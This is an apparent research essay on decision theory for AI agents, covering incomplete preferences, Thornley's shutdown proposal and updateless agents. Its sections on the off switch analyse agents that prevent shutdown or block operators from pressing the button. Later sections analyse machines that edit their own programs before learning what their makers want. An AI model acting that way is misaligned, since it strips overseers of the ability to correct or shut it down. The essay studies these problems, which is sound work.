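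Armstrong expected his agent to become a maximiser as it made more decisions. Critics of incomplete preferences fear the same thing, which Petersen calls trammelling. Petersen proves that trammelling doesn't happen if the agent's options stay the same, even if it discovers further choices between them. If unforeseen options appear, the agent may fill some gaps in its preferences, but only up to a limit. All the options can be sorted into groups so that the agent can compare options within a group but not across groups. However many choices it faces, it can still choose arbitrarily between at least one option from each group.

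The two agents differ because Armstrong's rule requires more than avoiding loss. Suppose a machine that can't compare cake with pie swaps its cake for a pie on Monday and swaps back on Tuesday, both times for free, so it loses nothing. The only functions that can remain in Armstrong's *U* are those that value the two equally. If someone offers the machine a slightly better pie on Wednesday, it must therefore accept. Under Petersen's rule it may keep the cake, because it still has no preference between the cake and the better pie. Much of the lock-in that worried Armstrong thus comes from requiring every past decision to fit one utility function, and designers could relax that requirement without letting the agent lose pointlessly.

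A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* thought that the proof had only moved all the trammelling to time zero, because an agent that picks one acceptable plan at the start and follows it then acts as though it had complete preferences. AlexMennen had made a very similar point about breaking circles early. Petersen answered that picking an option doesn't reveal a preference for it. A mule that can't compare hay with water may walk to the hay, and anyone watching can then predict where it will end up, but it may go to the water if someone offers it the same choice tomorrow.

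The dispute bears on a common forecast that advanced AI systems are likely to behave as if they maximised expected utility. Bales's *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* discusses the argument that they will do so because otherwise a series of trades could leave them with a guaranteed loss. Armstrong's unlosing agent avoids such trades and, in retrospect, always seems to have been maximising some utility function, but nobody could have said beforehand which one. Even if the argument were sound, we could infer very little from it about what such an agent will do next.

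Gaps in an agent's preferences cause another problem when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a machine wants both cakes and pies but has no fixed rate of exchange between them, so it prefers one prospect to another only if the first is better at every rate. It can choose a gamble that gives it an even chance of ten cakes or ten pies, or it can have four of each for certain. If a cake has weight *w* and a pie has weight 1 − *w*, the gamble is worth 5 and the certain option 4, whatever *w* is, so the machine prefers the gamble. But it doesn't prefer ten cakes to four of each, because ten cakes would be worse if cakes counted for little. Nor does it prefer ten pies, which would be worse if pies counted for little. However the gamble turns out, the machine gets something it doesn't prefer to what it gave up.

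Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, proves that this kind of conflict is hard to avoid. Negative Dominance is the principle that if one lottery is better than another, at least one of its possible outcomes must be better than at least one of the other's. With a rich enough range of options and incomplete preferences, the principle is incompatible with the independence axiom. In *Of marbles and matchsticks*, Lederman (2023) asks whether a puzzle of this sort shows that rationality requires complete preferences, and develops a theory of choice for agents with incomplete preferences.

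### Gaps and the off switch

The most ambitious use of incomplete preferences is in the shutdown problem. Thornley has shown that, under six assumptions, an agent acts on its preference between the prospects of being shut down and of continuing to run. The assumptions, listed in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, include transitivity, planning by backward induction, and a ranking of two options that doesn't depend on what else is available. The agent will therefore prevent shutdown if it thinks it can do more good by running, and cause shutdown if it thinks that would be better.

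In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley proposes giving the agent no preference between courses of events in which it shuts down at different times. It can still prefer one course of events to another if the shutdown comes at the same time in both. If it wants more money, it will try to make as much as possible before any given shutdown, but it won't pay to move the shutdown forwards or backwards. Armstrong's indifferent agent reaches a similar result by compensation, while Thornley's proposal relies on this lack of preference and needs no negative utility term.

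The proposal fails if the agent has a reason to complete its preferences. *Why Not Subagents?*, by John Wentworth and David Lorell, argues that it does. Wentworth had once written about an agent that prefers whichever pizza it already has, anchovy or mushroom, and so never trades one for the other. He had thought this harmless. He now holds that incomplete preferences lead an agent to follow a strategy that another strategy beats. On this view, the agent could gain by committing in advance to make, with certain probabilities, trades it would otherwise refuse, and these commitments would complete its preferences. Petersen wrote partly to rebut that claim.

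The commenter who said the trammelling happens at time zero also applied the objection to the off switch. An agent might find two plans acceptable, one in which somebody presses the button and one in which nobody does. If it picks one at the start and sticks to it, it will make sure either that somebody presses the button or that nobody can. Its operators have then lost control of it, even though it had no preference between the plans beforehand. Petersen agreed that having both plans available doesn't by itself make an agent safe to shut down. The gap in the agent's preferences is meant to stop it from caring about shifts in the probability of shutdown, and Thornley's proposal adds requirements meant to keep it from interfering with the button.

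## Trades between the values an agent might have had

An updating agent with a good value map does as well as an updateless value loader on the cake-or-death problems, because what an agent gets in one world never depends on what it would have done in another. A predictor can create that kind of dependence, and then the two agents act differently.

Suppose a machine's makers want it to value either dogs or apples, and it considers the two equally likely until they tell it "dogs". An honest predictor then asks it to give up 1 unit of dog value. If the makers had wanted apples, the predictor would have produced 10 units of apple value, but only if it predicted that the machine would give up the dog value when told "dogs". This is counterfactual mugging with the makers' wishes in place of the coin.

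The updating machine has ruled out the world where apples matter, so it refuses to pay. The updateless value loader uses its original beliefs to score the policy of paying, and gets 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5. Refusing scores 0, so it pays. Its makers want dogs, so they end up with less of what they want than if they had built the updating machine.

The figure of 4.5 depends on how the designers weighed a unit of apple value against a unit of dog value. If they had divided apple utility by 20, the 10 units would count as 0.5, and paying would be worth 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.25. The machine would then refuse, as it would for any divisor above 10.

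### Choices that don't reveal the exchange rate

The machine's answer to the predictor shows whether its divisor is above or below 10. But after it has learned its values, its ordinary choices, whose results don't depend on what it would have done in another world, give no evidence about the divisor. If it knows that dogs matter and has to choose between three dogs for certain and an even chance of eight, it takes the gamble, which is worth four dogs on average. If it had learned that apples matter, it would make the same choice with apples, whether or not its designers had divided apple utility by 20. A machine would have the same trouble learning the exchange rate from the ordinary choices of people who already know what they value.

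Choices made before learning do depend on the exchange rate. Suppose the machine has time either to build a kennel, which adds 1 unit of dog value if dogs turn out to matter, or to plant an orchard, which adds 10 units of apple value if apples do. On the first scale, the orchard is worth 5 in expectation and the kennel 0.5. With apple utility divided by 20, the orchard is worth only 0.25, so the machine builds the kennel. An updating agent also needs an exchange rate for choices like this, but only until it learns which value is the right one. The updateless agent goes on using the rate for as long as predictors make offers. Dividing apple utility by 20 has the same effect on the machine's choices as making apples 20 times less likely to matter relative to dogs.

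Moral philosophers have the same difficulty when they ask how someone should act if she doesn't know which moral theory is true. A popular answer is to multiply each theory's score for an option by the theory's probability and add up the results. Makins (2025) aims to repair this method in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*. In his example, a lottery winner can give her money to a malaria charity or to her family. She gives a probability of 0.4 to an impartial theory, which scores the charity at 1,000 and the family at 10, and 0.6 to a theory that favours relatives, which scores the charity at 40 and the family at 60. The totals are 424 for the charity and 40 for the family, so the method favours the charity.

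But each theory fixes only the relative sizes of the differences between its own scores. Dividing all the impartial theory's scores by 50 leaves its recommendations unchanged, yet the family now wins by about 36 to 32. Makins calls this the Scale Problem. He separates it from the Reference Problem, which arises because some theories' concepts of moral worth differ so much that comparing their units may not make sense.

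His remedy is to ask how much the person would desire each option if the theory were true, instead of how much value the theory gives it. All the scores then come from one person's desires. This is promising for the lottery winner, who has desires to consult. The dog machine has only what its designers gave it, so the designers would have to ask how much they would want apples if apples were what they ought to want.

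### The exchange between Ngo and Soto

UDT, as Dai stated it, takes the utility function as given from the beginning. The AI researcher Richard Ngo questioned this in *Richard Ngo's Shortform*. He was discussing UDT2, a later version in which an agent facing a decision goes back to an earlier state of belief, briefly searches for the policy that best serves its goal by those beliefs, and then applies that policy to its present situation. Ngo found it suspicious that the agent sets aside almost everything it has learned but keeps its present goal. He asked how an agent that goes back so far that it no longer knows who or where it is could know what it cares about.

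He considered having the earlier agent choose a policy that serves all the utility functions it might later have, but noted that there is no canonical way to add them up. He then suggested that the agent also choose a rule, *V*, for deriving values from evidence. He withdrew this version in an edit, presumably because an agent free to choose *V* could pick whatever values were easiest to satisfy. In his final version, the agent also goes back to its earlier preferences, including those about how its values should develop, and chooses the policy and rule that serve them best.

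The main replies are apparently by Martín Soto, who also wrote *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024). Soto thought the agent could avoid the problem by trying to maximise an unknown quantity *U*, with dogs and apples as means to it. The agent might then learn that dogs or apples yield a lot of *U*. Ngo answered that nobody can observe *U*, so the agent still needs *V* to turn its experience into beliefs about *U*. Soto agreed, but said that once somebody supplies *V*, the agent can treat its output as one more observation and follow UDT unchanged.

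Both are right on this point. Somebody has to specify *V*, and UDT provides no way to judge which *V* is good. But Armstrong and colleagues showed that any such learning rule amounts to one fixed utility function over histories, which supports Soto's claim that the theory itself needn't change.

Soto was not recommending the agent he described. He thought it would sacrifice too much for worlds in which it cares a lot about things that are easy to produce, as the dog machine does when apples are easy to make. Ngo thought this was fine, and gave an example. In world L, lollipops are easy to make and paperclips are hard, and in world P it is the other way round. You want paperclips and find yourself in L. Someone who wants lollipops tells you that, before finding out which world this was, they committed to giving you all their resources in P, provided that you would give them all of yours in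 L. Under UDT, you should give them your resources.

Suppose each of you can make 10 of the easy thing or 1 of the hard thing. Without the deal, you expect 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5 paperclips. With it, the two of you together make none in L and 20 in P, for an expected 10. The other side gains as much in lollipops.

Ngo's example also differs from the deal with the dogs because you want paperclips in both worlds, so you can compare the outcomes in paperclips without an exchange rate. The dog machine gives up dogs and gets no dogs in any world. The example is a good defence of trade between agents whose values are settled, but a weaker defence of giving something up for values an agent might have had.

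Soto also held that any agent that simply maximises expected value "gets mugged everywhere", meaning that it takes every bet its beliefs make attractive, however strange, such as one that pays off only in a world where 1 + 1 = 3. Ngo replied that nobody should hand everything over to a pain-maximiser who points out that pain happens to be easy to create, and that getting mugged sometimes doesn't mean getting mugged everywhere. Soto answered that an agent could avoid the bad bets by never holding extreme beliefs, but this would only move the problem into how it forms its beliefs.

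Whether the dog machine accepts a trade depends on the probability it gives apples and the size of the offer. If that probability is only 0.01, an offer of 10 units has an expected gain of 0.1 and an expected loss of 0.99, so the machine refuses. At 100 units the expected gain is 1, so it accepts. If there is no limit on what a candidate set of values can put at stake, some offer will always be large enough for the machine to accept. Makins and others call this swamping. Designers could impose a limit by scaling every candidate so that its best and worst outcomes differ by 1. Apples could then never contribute more than 0.01, and the machine would give up at most about one per cent of everything at stake in dogs. This seems a sensible precaution, though no evidence supports this choice of scale either.

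Soto also complained that a rule fixed at the start describes "completely crystallized rigid values", while real agents build their values up slowly as their concepts and ways of planning change. The rule could be as general as "run a copy of me thinking about ethics", but he thought this hides the messy process inside *V* without describing it. Ngo ended his first post suspicious of the whole picture in which an agent goes back to an earlier self and lets it make commitments. Another participant pointed out that writers on UDT originally assumed that an agent's preferences never change. A fixed *V* covers any procedure that designers can write down, but it is less clear whether it covers values that involve concepts the agent doesn't have yet.

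### Values that reach into other worlds

The same trouble can arise without a predictor. *Geometric UDT*, a post apparently by Abram Demski, describes a case in which people want either puppies or rainbows, with even odds, and a superintelligent machine can find out which within three seconds of being switched on. Filling a world with rainbows is worth 100 if people want rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they want puppies, because puppies are harder to make. If each candidate set of values concerns only the world in which it is correct, the best policy is to find out which one people want and make that.

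Some values aren't limited in this way. Someone who loves puppies may also care about puppies in worlds where people want rainbows. The post calls such values "nosy neighbors" and considers the case where they give both worlds equal weight.

| Policy | Values concern their own world only | Values concern both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Puppies in both worlds | 45 | 90 |
| Rainbows in both worlds | 50 | 100 |
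| Whatever people want in each world | 95 | 95 |
| The opposite of what they want | 0 | 95 |

In the right-hand column, a UDT agent makes rainbows everywhere and ignores anything it could learn about its makers. This choice again depends on the exchange rate, because the agent would make puppies everywhere if puppies were worth 101.

A designer could give nosy values a probability of zero, but the post's author thinks human values may be nosy. Somebody in the puppy world might run a detailed simulation of the rainbow world, and people might care about what happens in it. The Game of Life is a simple mathematical system that generates moving patterns on a grid. Anyone who cares about those patterns even when no computer is running them already has nosy values.

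One commenter thought the machine was right to make rainbows. If neither set of values depends on which world the machine is in, the commenter argued, it has no reason to find out and should make whatever takes fewer resources. The author replied that this is correct if the even odds describe what people want, but not if they describe uncertainty about people's true values. The author also argued that one can know a policy is better by those true values without knowing what they are. That claim is too strong when the alternative is to make rainbows everywhere. If the true values favor rainbows, the all-rainbow policy scores 200 by those values, while giving each world what its people want scores 100. The second policy guarantees some value under both candidate sets of values, but one needs a reason to prefer that guarantee to the higher average.

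### Letting the candidates bargain

*Geometric UDT* gets such a guarantee by treating the candidate values as parties to a negotiation. If they fail to agree, the machine does what an updating agent would do. Otherwise it picks the policy that maximizes the product of the candidates' gains over that default, a rule known as the Nash bargaining solution. It must also exclude policies that leave any candidate worse off than the default because, as a commenter noticed, two losses multiply to a positive number.

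In the puppy case the machine stays with the default, since any extra rainbows would replace puppies. It also won't give up dogs for apples, because the dog values would lose 1 and gain nothing. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) makes the same point about ordinary counterfactual mugging, where the branch that pays can get nothing in return from the branch that benefits.

The result changes if the predictor also makes the reverse offer. Suppose it asks for 1 unit of apple value in the apple world, and gives 10 units of dog value in the dog world if the machine would have given up that unit in the apple world. The first two columns of figures show what each candidate gets on its own scale.

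| When the machine pays | Dog value if dogs are right | Apple value if apples are right | Expected utility, original scale | Expected utility, apples divided by 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only if dogs are right | −1 | 10 | 4.5 | −0.25 |
| Only if apples are right | 10 | −1 | 4.5 | 4.975 |
| In both cases | 9 | 9 | 9 | 4.725 |

A UDT agent with the second scale gives something up only if the apple values are right. In effect, it takes the dogs and gains nothing by the apple values in return. The bargaining agent gives something up in both cases, for a product of 9 × 9 = 81. Dividing apple utility by 20 divides every product by 20, so the ranking stays the same and the designers can leave the exchange rate unsettled. The updating agent never gives anything up, so it gets 0 where it could have had 9, whichever values are right.

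The bargaining agent is not following UDT with its original beliefs. Its policy maximises expected utility, but under probabilities determined by the negotiation. The method also fails if two candidates are exact opposites. Whatever one gains, the other loses, so the only policies left give both a gain of zero. The product of all the candidates' gains is then zero for every remaining policy, even one that would help all the others. The post suggests negotiating only within a coalition chosen to include human values with very high probability, which requires designers to know a good deal about those values already.

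### Values nobody had thought of

An agent can't bargain on behalf of candidate values that nobody has conceived of. In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin ask what an updateless agent should do when it becomes aware of a possibility that its original beliefs left out. It can't update in the usual way, because it never gave the possibility a probability. A closed-minded agent ignores the discovery and keeps to its plan. An open-minded agent asks what probability, in its present view, it should have given the possibility at the start. It then considers the policies consistent with what it has already done, and switches to the one that would have been best given its revised initial beliefs.

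In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. Alice's opponent moves first and can predict her perfectly. She gets 0 if he swerves and she dares, −1 if he dares and she swerves, and −10 if they crash. She plans to dare whatever he does, expecting him to foresee this and swerve. Then she sees him dare, and it occurs to her for the first time that some drivers dare regardless.

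Let *p* be the probability she should have given to meeting such a driver. Always daring is worth −10*p*, since she crashes only into him. Swerving when her opponent dares is worth −1, because the ordinary predictor foresees it and also dares. The open-minded Alice therefore swerves if *p* is greater than 1/10. She is still not an updating agent, because if *p* were 0.05 she would keep to the plan of always daring, which is worth −0.5, even after seeing her opponent dare, when she could infer that he is reckless and that she is about to crash.

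The ordinary predictor can exploit Alice's open-mindedness. If he foresees that she will swerve once she has thought of reckless drivers, he can dare just to make her think of them, and she gets −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues show that no agent can always both follow the policy that is best by its revised beliefs and avoid this kind of exploitation. They prefer the agent that follows the best policy. Dagon, a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Open-minded updatelessness*, objected that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value. The reply was that it gives up no expected value in the relevant sense. If *p* is 1/2, keeping the commitment is worth −5 and revoking it is worth −1. Dagon's objection holds by Alice's original beliefs, but she now thinks those beliefs left out something important.

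The post leaves open whether agents should also be open-minded about their values. It mentions that an agent might want to become closed-minded if it feared ending up with preferences it doesn't endorse now.

The answer seems to depend on the value map. Suppose the makers of the cake-or-death machine say "pie", which the machine has never considered. If its map counts whatever they want as right, the machine has simply left a possible world, the one where they want pie, out of its beliefs. It can ask how likely that world should have seemed and choose its policy again, though it will also need a scale for pie's value. If the map covers only cake and death, adding pie would replace the machine's goal, and its current goal gives it no reason to do that.

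A machine of the first kind is vulnerable to Alice's problem. A predictor could mention that its makers might have wanted pebbles, and offer a million pebbles in the world where they did for one dog in this one. If the machine decides that pebbles should have had a probability of one in 100,000 and counts each pebble as one unit of value, the offer is worth 10 units, and it gives up the dog. Anyone who can introduce new values to such a machine can profit from them unless its designers have limited how much weight a new value can get.

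### Paying, or siding with the values one has learned

The argument for giving up the dogs is that, before the makers answered, a policy of doing so was best by the machine's own beliefs and scale. If the machine had known then that it would later refuse, it would have had a reason to rewrite itself. A more practical consideration is that, when offers run both ways, a machine that always acts on what it has learned will turn down trades that benefit every set of values it might have had.

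One objection is that Omega's victim would have wanted the $10,000 if the coin had come up heads, whereas nobody who wants dogs gains anything from the apples. The even odds may also reflect only the machine's uncertainty. If its makers knew all along that they wanted dogs, they would never have accepted the gamble, and the machine's ignorance of their wishes is a poor reason to give up what they care about for people who don't exist. If the makers were unsure when they switched it on, they might have agreed to the trade, and the machine could claim to be acting as they would have wanted, but it would still need to know at what exchange rate they would have agreed.

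A commenter on *Geometric UDT* noticed that the humans' own uncertainty plays no active part in the puppies example, and proposed having the machine aim only for its own actions to match the values it finds. Such a machine wouldn't make rainbows in a puppy world or give up dogs for apples that a predictor makes elsewhere. But it would also refuse the offer that runs both ways.

Demski suggests that an agent should update on some questions and not on others. He imagines designers who can't tell which of two sets of prior beliefs is really humanity's, although their AI will be able to. If acting on a compromise between the two would be catastrophic according to the correct one, the designers will want the AI to update fully on which is correct and stay updateless about everything else. A machine that treated values this way would pay Omega when a coin toss decides how many dogs there will be,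 but refuse when the uncertainty was about whether dogs matter at all. This seems the better design for a machine whose makers already know what they want, and they could still add an exception for trades that benefit every candidate set of values.

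## Priors, computation and successors

If an agent should update on some questions but not others, someone has to decide which. In the problems so far, the answer was part of the setup. The coin is fair, the predictor is honest, and the agent's original beliefs match that description. A machine operating in the real world would need original beliefs about everything, and under UDT it would judge its policies by those beliefs for as long as it ran.

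### Lizard World

An agent that meets Omega in real life has presumably been running for some time and has good evidence that the offer is genuine. In *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, Demski points out that this evidence isn't enough to make a UDT agent pay. The agent's original beliefs, or prior, must also contain no stronger reason to refuse.

His example is an agent whose prior gives it an even chance of ending up on Earth or in Lizard World. The lizards value updating for its own sake, and they richly reward any agent that follows the same policy as an updating agent. Suppose the reward is $10,000, and on Earth the agent will meet Omega on Nesov's terms.

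| Policy | Value on Earth | Value in Lizard World | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay Omega | $4,950 | $0 | $2,475 |
| Refuse | $0 | $10,000 | $5,000 |

The agent refuses, as it would for any reward above $4,950. It does so even if it has spent thirty years on Earth without meeting a generous lizard, because a policy's score doesn't depend on what the agent has seen. A lower prior probability for Lizard World only raises the reward needed for the agent to refuse. At one chance in a million, the lizards would have to offer about $4.95 billion.

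A commenter replied that an ordinary Bayesian has the same problem. If its prior gives enough weight to a god who rewards people after death for not eating apples, it will never eat one. The commenter expected a reasonable prior to give such gods little weight, which would solve both problems. Demski answered that an updating agent has other defences. Evidence can lower the probability it gives to the god, and its designers can correct its estimates of what actions are worth. Neither defence changes the prior weight of Lizard World, which is the only weight UDT uses.

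Another commenter observed that the lizards matter only if they outweigh the worlds where updating is punished. Demski conceded that he had overstated his case, though he thought it unlikely that everything would cancel out. Capping the reward in any world seems a more dependable defence. With a cap of $1 million, the lizards affect this choice only if their world has a prior probability above about 0.5 per cent. The designers would still have to check that the combined probability of many unlikely worlds of this kind doesn't reach that threshold.

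### Letting evidence in slowly

In another of Demski's cases, Omega asks for $100 because its coin landed tails, then returns every week and asks again because of the same toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000 each week that it predicted the agent would pay after tails. By the agent's prior, being willing to pay has an expected value of $4,950 each week, so a UDT agent pays forever. Demski suspects that many readers who would happily pay in the first week will feel foolish doing so by the hundredth.

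Demski considers a condition called Eventual Learning. At time *t* the agent follows UDT, but its prior includes everything it had observed up to some earlier time *n(t)*, and *n(t)* grows without limit. If *n(t)* were equal to *t*, the agent would be an updating agent. He wants the evidence to enter the prior more slowly, so that the agent can still make bargains like Omega's.

Suppose the agent's prior runs a year behind its observations. If Omega asks for $100 each week over the same coin toss, the agent pays 52 times, a total of $5,200, and then stops because its prior now includes the fact that the coin landed tails. If Omega tosses a new coin each week, the agent pays every time, because its year-old beliefs give each new toss even odds. After enough time on Earth, the agent also stops making sacrifices to please the lizards.

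This agent isn't dynamically consistent. In the first week it can foresee that it will stop paying after a year, and by its first-week prior, each later refusal loses $4,950. It therefore has a reason to rewrite itself to stop updating its prior on new evidence.

An alternative condition, Learning-UDT, avoids the inconsistency by restricting the original prior. The agent must still follow the prior it began with, but must eventually act in the way that is best according to each of its later, better informed sets of beliefs. A prior can satisfy this only if it limits how much the agent's behaviour in one world can matter in others. The designers would have to rule out Lizard World and Omega's endless visits without evidence that they aren't real. Demski leaves open whether anyone can construct such a prior that is also broad enough to learn from. He offers Eventual Learning mainly to show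 how easily UDT can fail to learn, and doesn't necessarily endorse it as a rule of rationality.

One commenter thought no general solution exists, because an agent that updates can be hurt by what it learns and an agent that doesn't update is stuck with its first beliefs. Demski hoped for a compromise in which the agent pays Omega only some of the time. In his rough calculation, the agent starts with $500, Omega will ask five times, and the heads and tails branches bargain by maximising the product of their final wealth. Paying twice gives 20,500 × 300 = 6,150,000, slightly more than the 6,100,000 from paying three times. This assumes that each branch would have nothing if negotiations failed, although the tails branch could keep its $500.

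UDT still responds to some evidence. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes a version of the problem in which Omega's coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. Omega shows the agent some practice tosses before the real one. If the real toss lands heads, Omega asks for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100 if it would have paid on heads. Paying is worthwhile if the chance of heads is below 10/11.

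Whether a UDT agent updates on the practice tosses depends on how Omega makes its prediction. If Omega predicts what the agent would do after the tosses it actually saw, the agent updates on them as a statistician would. After nine heads in ten tosses it puts the chance of heads at 10/12, so it pays. After ten heads in ten it puts the chance at 11/12, so it refuses. But Omega might instead award the $100 with a probability equal to the agent's chance of paying, averaged over all the practice tosses it could have seen. Paying after ten heads then raises the chance of winning the prize in cases where the practice tosses came out differently, so the agent pays whatever it has seen.

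### More policies than anyone can list

Even with a good prior, an agent can't compare all complete policies once it has more than a few things to remember. Suppose a machine receives one of two signals each day and then chooses between two actions. Over ten days it could have any of 2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 records of past signals. A policy must give an action for each record, so there are 2^2046 policies, a number with 616 digits.

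An updating machine that remembers everything can work backwards from the tenth day, making one comparison for each record, or 2,046 in all. A UDT machine can take the same shortcut if what happens after one record doesn't depend on what it would have done after another. When a predictor creates that dependence, as in the problems people invented UDT to solve, the machine may have to consider the records together.

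Demski and colleagues don't think anyone could build a powerful agent that chooses its whole policy in one big computation. A realistic agent has to do some new computation when it meets a new situation. They therefore prefer UDT 1.0, Dai's original version, which picks one action at a time, even though an agent using it has trouble coordinating with its other selves.

### Facts an agent learns by thinking

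A standard Bayesian gives probability 1 to every mathematical truth, including those nobody has proved. Real reasoners can't do this. A machine might have a chess engine's complete program and still not know the engine's next move until it runs the program. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call this logical uncertainty and list combining it with UDT among the open problems of decision theory.

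Suppose Omega uses a digit of pi in place of a coin, and asks for $100 because the trillionth digit is odd. A UDT agent that hasn't worked out the digit, and considers odd and even equally likely, pays as it would after a coin toss. If it works out the digit and lets the answer guide its choice, it refuses. But the agent can't ignore arithmetic altogether, because it needs some even for simple tasks like doubling a recipe.

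Demski finds the argument for paying Omega weaker when the digit comes earlier in pi. Almost everyone knows that pi begins 3.14, and few people would give Omega $100 because the first decimal digit might have been even. The designers must decide where, between the first digit and the trillionth, to set the limit of what the agent's original self already knew.

Going back to before the agent had done any thinking doesn't avoid the decision. Demski and colleagues discuss logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements so that no computationally easy betting strategy can keep exploiting them. The probabilities improve over time, but the early ones can be almost anything. Demski and colleagues call such a prior terrible and doubt that an agent should keep commitments it would have made on that basis.

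It is also unclear what such an agent observes, because a machine's beliefs change as it thinks, even if nothing happens outside it. Demski and colleagues suggest treating its complete list of probabilities as the observation, so that a policy assigns an action to every possible state of belief. But a sentence stating this list is far longer than any sentence the machine has yet assigned a probability. Sam Eisenstat devised a way to fill in the missing probabilities, and Soto proposed a rule for extending general beliefs to particular cases, including those that take very long sentences to state. Demski and colleagues conjecture that some combination of such rules would let UDT 1.0 work for a limited reasoner.

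An agent that reasons well about itself can also make a bad choice because of what it proves. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, an agent must choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, and it searches for proofs about the result of each choice. Suppose it proves the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing". It then takes the $5, which makes the whole statement true. The part about the $10 is true because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in logic "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. Löb's theorem, a result about what formal systems can prove about their own proofs, implies that an agent of this design will find such a proof if it searches for long enough. Dai's "mathematical intuition" *M*, which a UDT agent uses to judge its policies, would have to avoid conclusions like this.

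### Committing before thinking

An agent might also do better to ignore facts about what other agents are likely to do. In the game of Chicken, suppose both drivers follow UDT, and each thinks there is a 1/20 chance that the other will dare regardless. Each also expects that if it stops to think about its opponent, the opponent will foresee this and dare, forcing it to swerve and lose 1. A crash would lose each driver 10, so committing at once to dare has an expected loss of only 10 × 1/20 = 0.5. Both therefore commit, and they crash. This is a commitment race, in which each side rushes to bind itself before it learns something that would make it give way.

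Defenders of UDT correctly object that information can't hurt an updateless agent, because its policy already specifies what it will do with anything it learns. It can study its opponent as closely as it likes and still refuse to swerve, so it is misleading to describe UDT agents as afraid to learn. But the drivers crashed because of their priors about each other, and knowing more afterwards doesn't help if their policy is to disregard it.

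If an agent learns everything first and then chooses which facts to act on, its choice will depend on everything it has learned, and an opponent who can predict the choice could exploit it. The agent could avoid this by making the choice independent of what it has learned, but it would then be relying on its prior again.

Designers could also build an agent that updates on what it calculates but stays updateless about what it observes. It would never have a reason to avoid thinking, and it would still pay Omega after a coin toss. It would lose the bargains that depend on digits of pi, but this may matter little if such offers are rare. In a game like Chicken, though, an opponent that had committed itself without thinking could still force it to yield. The proposal is attractive mainly when most other agents make the same distinction.

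### Stopping from now on

An updating agent that can edit its own program has a reason to adopt UDT before it meets Omega, but not after it has seen the coin land tails. It therefore has a reason to stop updating on future observations, but no reason to set aside what it already knows. Its new prior would be its beliefs at the time of the edit, whereas UDT as Dai stated it uses the prior the agent had before its first observation.

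People sometimes argue that designers should build UDT agents from the start because other agents would want to turn themselves into UDT agents anyway. This argument is weakened by the fact that an agent that converts itself starts from what it already knows, while a newly built one may start from a broad prior. Designers already know a lot about their world, and a UDT agent with a broad prior would make sacrifices for worlds the designers know aren't real. The designers would do better to let the agent learn what they know before it stops updating, or to put their knowledge into its prior.

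The makers of a value-loading machine can't yet write down their own values, so they can't build that knowledge into it. Suppose one such machine will learn on Tuesday whether its makers want dogs or apples. If it expects a predictor to study its new program and offer it apples in exchange for dogs on the earlier terms, it gains on Monday by rewriting itself to accept. If it can't edit itself until Wednesday and has already heard "dogs", the change would only make it worse off. It can still adopt UDT on Wednesday, but only for later uncertainties, such as how many dogs there will be.

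The timing of the edit therefore determines whether the machine keeps making sacrifices for values its makers don't have. The makers would prefer it to wait until it has learned their values, but the machine, going by its Monday beliefs, would prefer to edit itself before they tell it what those values are. The makers could withhold the ability to edit its program until it knows enough, or give it a prior that makes it cautious about editing. Both seem sensible for a machine less capable than its makers, but somebody has to decide when it has finished learning, and people may want to keep correcting it for years.

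### When an agent keeps its own design

A UDT agent is supposed to have no motive to change its own design. Researchers say that a design with this property "tiles", by analogy with a tile pattern that repeats across a floor. In 2025, Demski and colleagues offered some preliminary proofs that UDT tiles. They knew of no earlier published proof.

In their model, some actions modify the agent by fixing what it will do after certain observations. Each has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unchanged. For example, a robot might rewire itself with a soldering iron or only pretend to. The agent has one prior and one utility function throughout.

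The simplest theorem shows that an agent using UDT 1.1, the version that compares complete policies, never strictly prefers to modify itself. It assumes that a policy's value depends only on outward behaviour. For any policy that includes self-modification, the agent could instead pretend to modify itself and later do the same things by choice, and this policy would have the same value. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because an agent that settles everything in a single choice never has to trust a later self.

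UDT 1.0 has to trust its later selves, but it can have good reason not to. In their example, an agent presses a red or a green button, loses its memory of this, and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for red twice and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other self is more than two-thirds likely to press red, it presses red too. Such an agent might well pay to have its program changed. Their second theorem excludes these cases by assuming that whenever a complete policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of its actions, taken separately, also looks at least as good. They admit that this comes close to assuming that the agent makes good decisions.

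The third theorem has the agent reason about its own procedure without knowing what that procedure will choose. It needs five assumptions.

- Limited Self-Modification: each modification fixes the agent's action after exactly one other observation, and can't force a further modification.
- Fine-Grained Fairness: modifying itself is worth the same to the agent as pretending to do so and then taking the forced action anyway.
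- Faith in Joint Argmax: the agent expects its procedure's choice for the other observation to be worth at least as much as the best pair of actions it could name now.
- Action Coordination: the agent is certain that the action that looks best for the other observation on its own also belongs to the best pair.
- Knowledge of Decision Procedure: the agent is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0, though it needn't know what it will do.

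Suppose a robot can rewire itself tonight so that it will bake a cake if a customer orders one tomorrow. Fine-Grained Fairness implies that rewiring is worth the same as pretending to rewire tonight and baking tomorrow, which can't be worth more than the best available pair of actions for the two days. The last three assumptions imply that the robot can expect at least as much if it does the best thing tonight and leaves tomorrow's choice to its usual procedure, so it gains nothing by rewiring itself. A fourth theorem reaches the same result with slightly different versions of the third and fourth assumptions.

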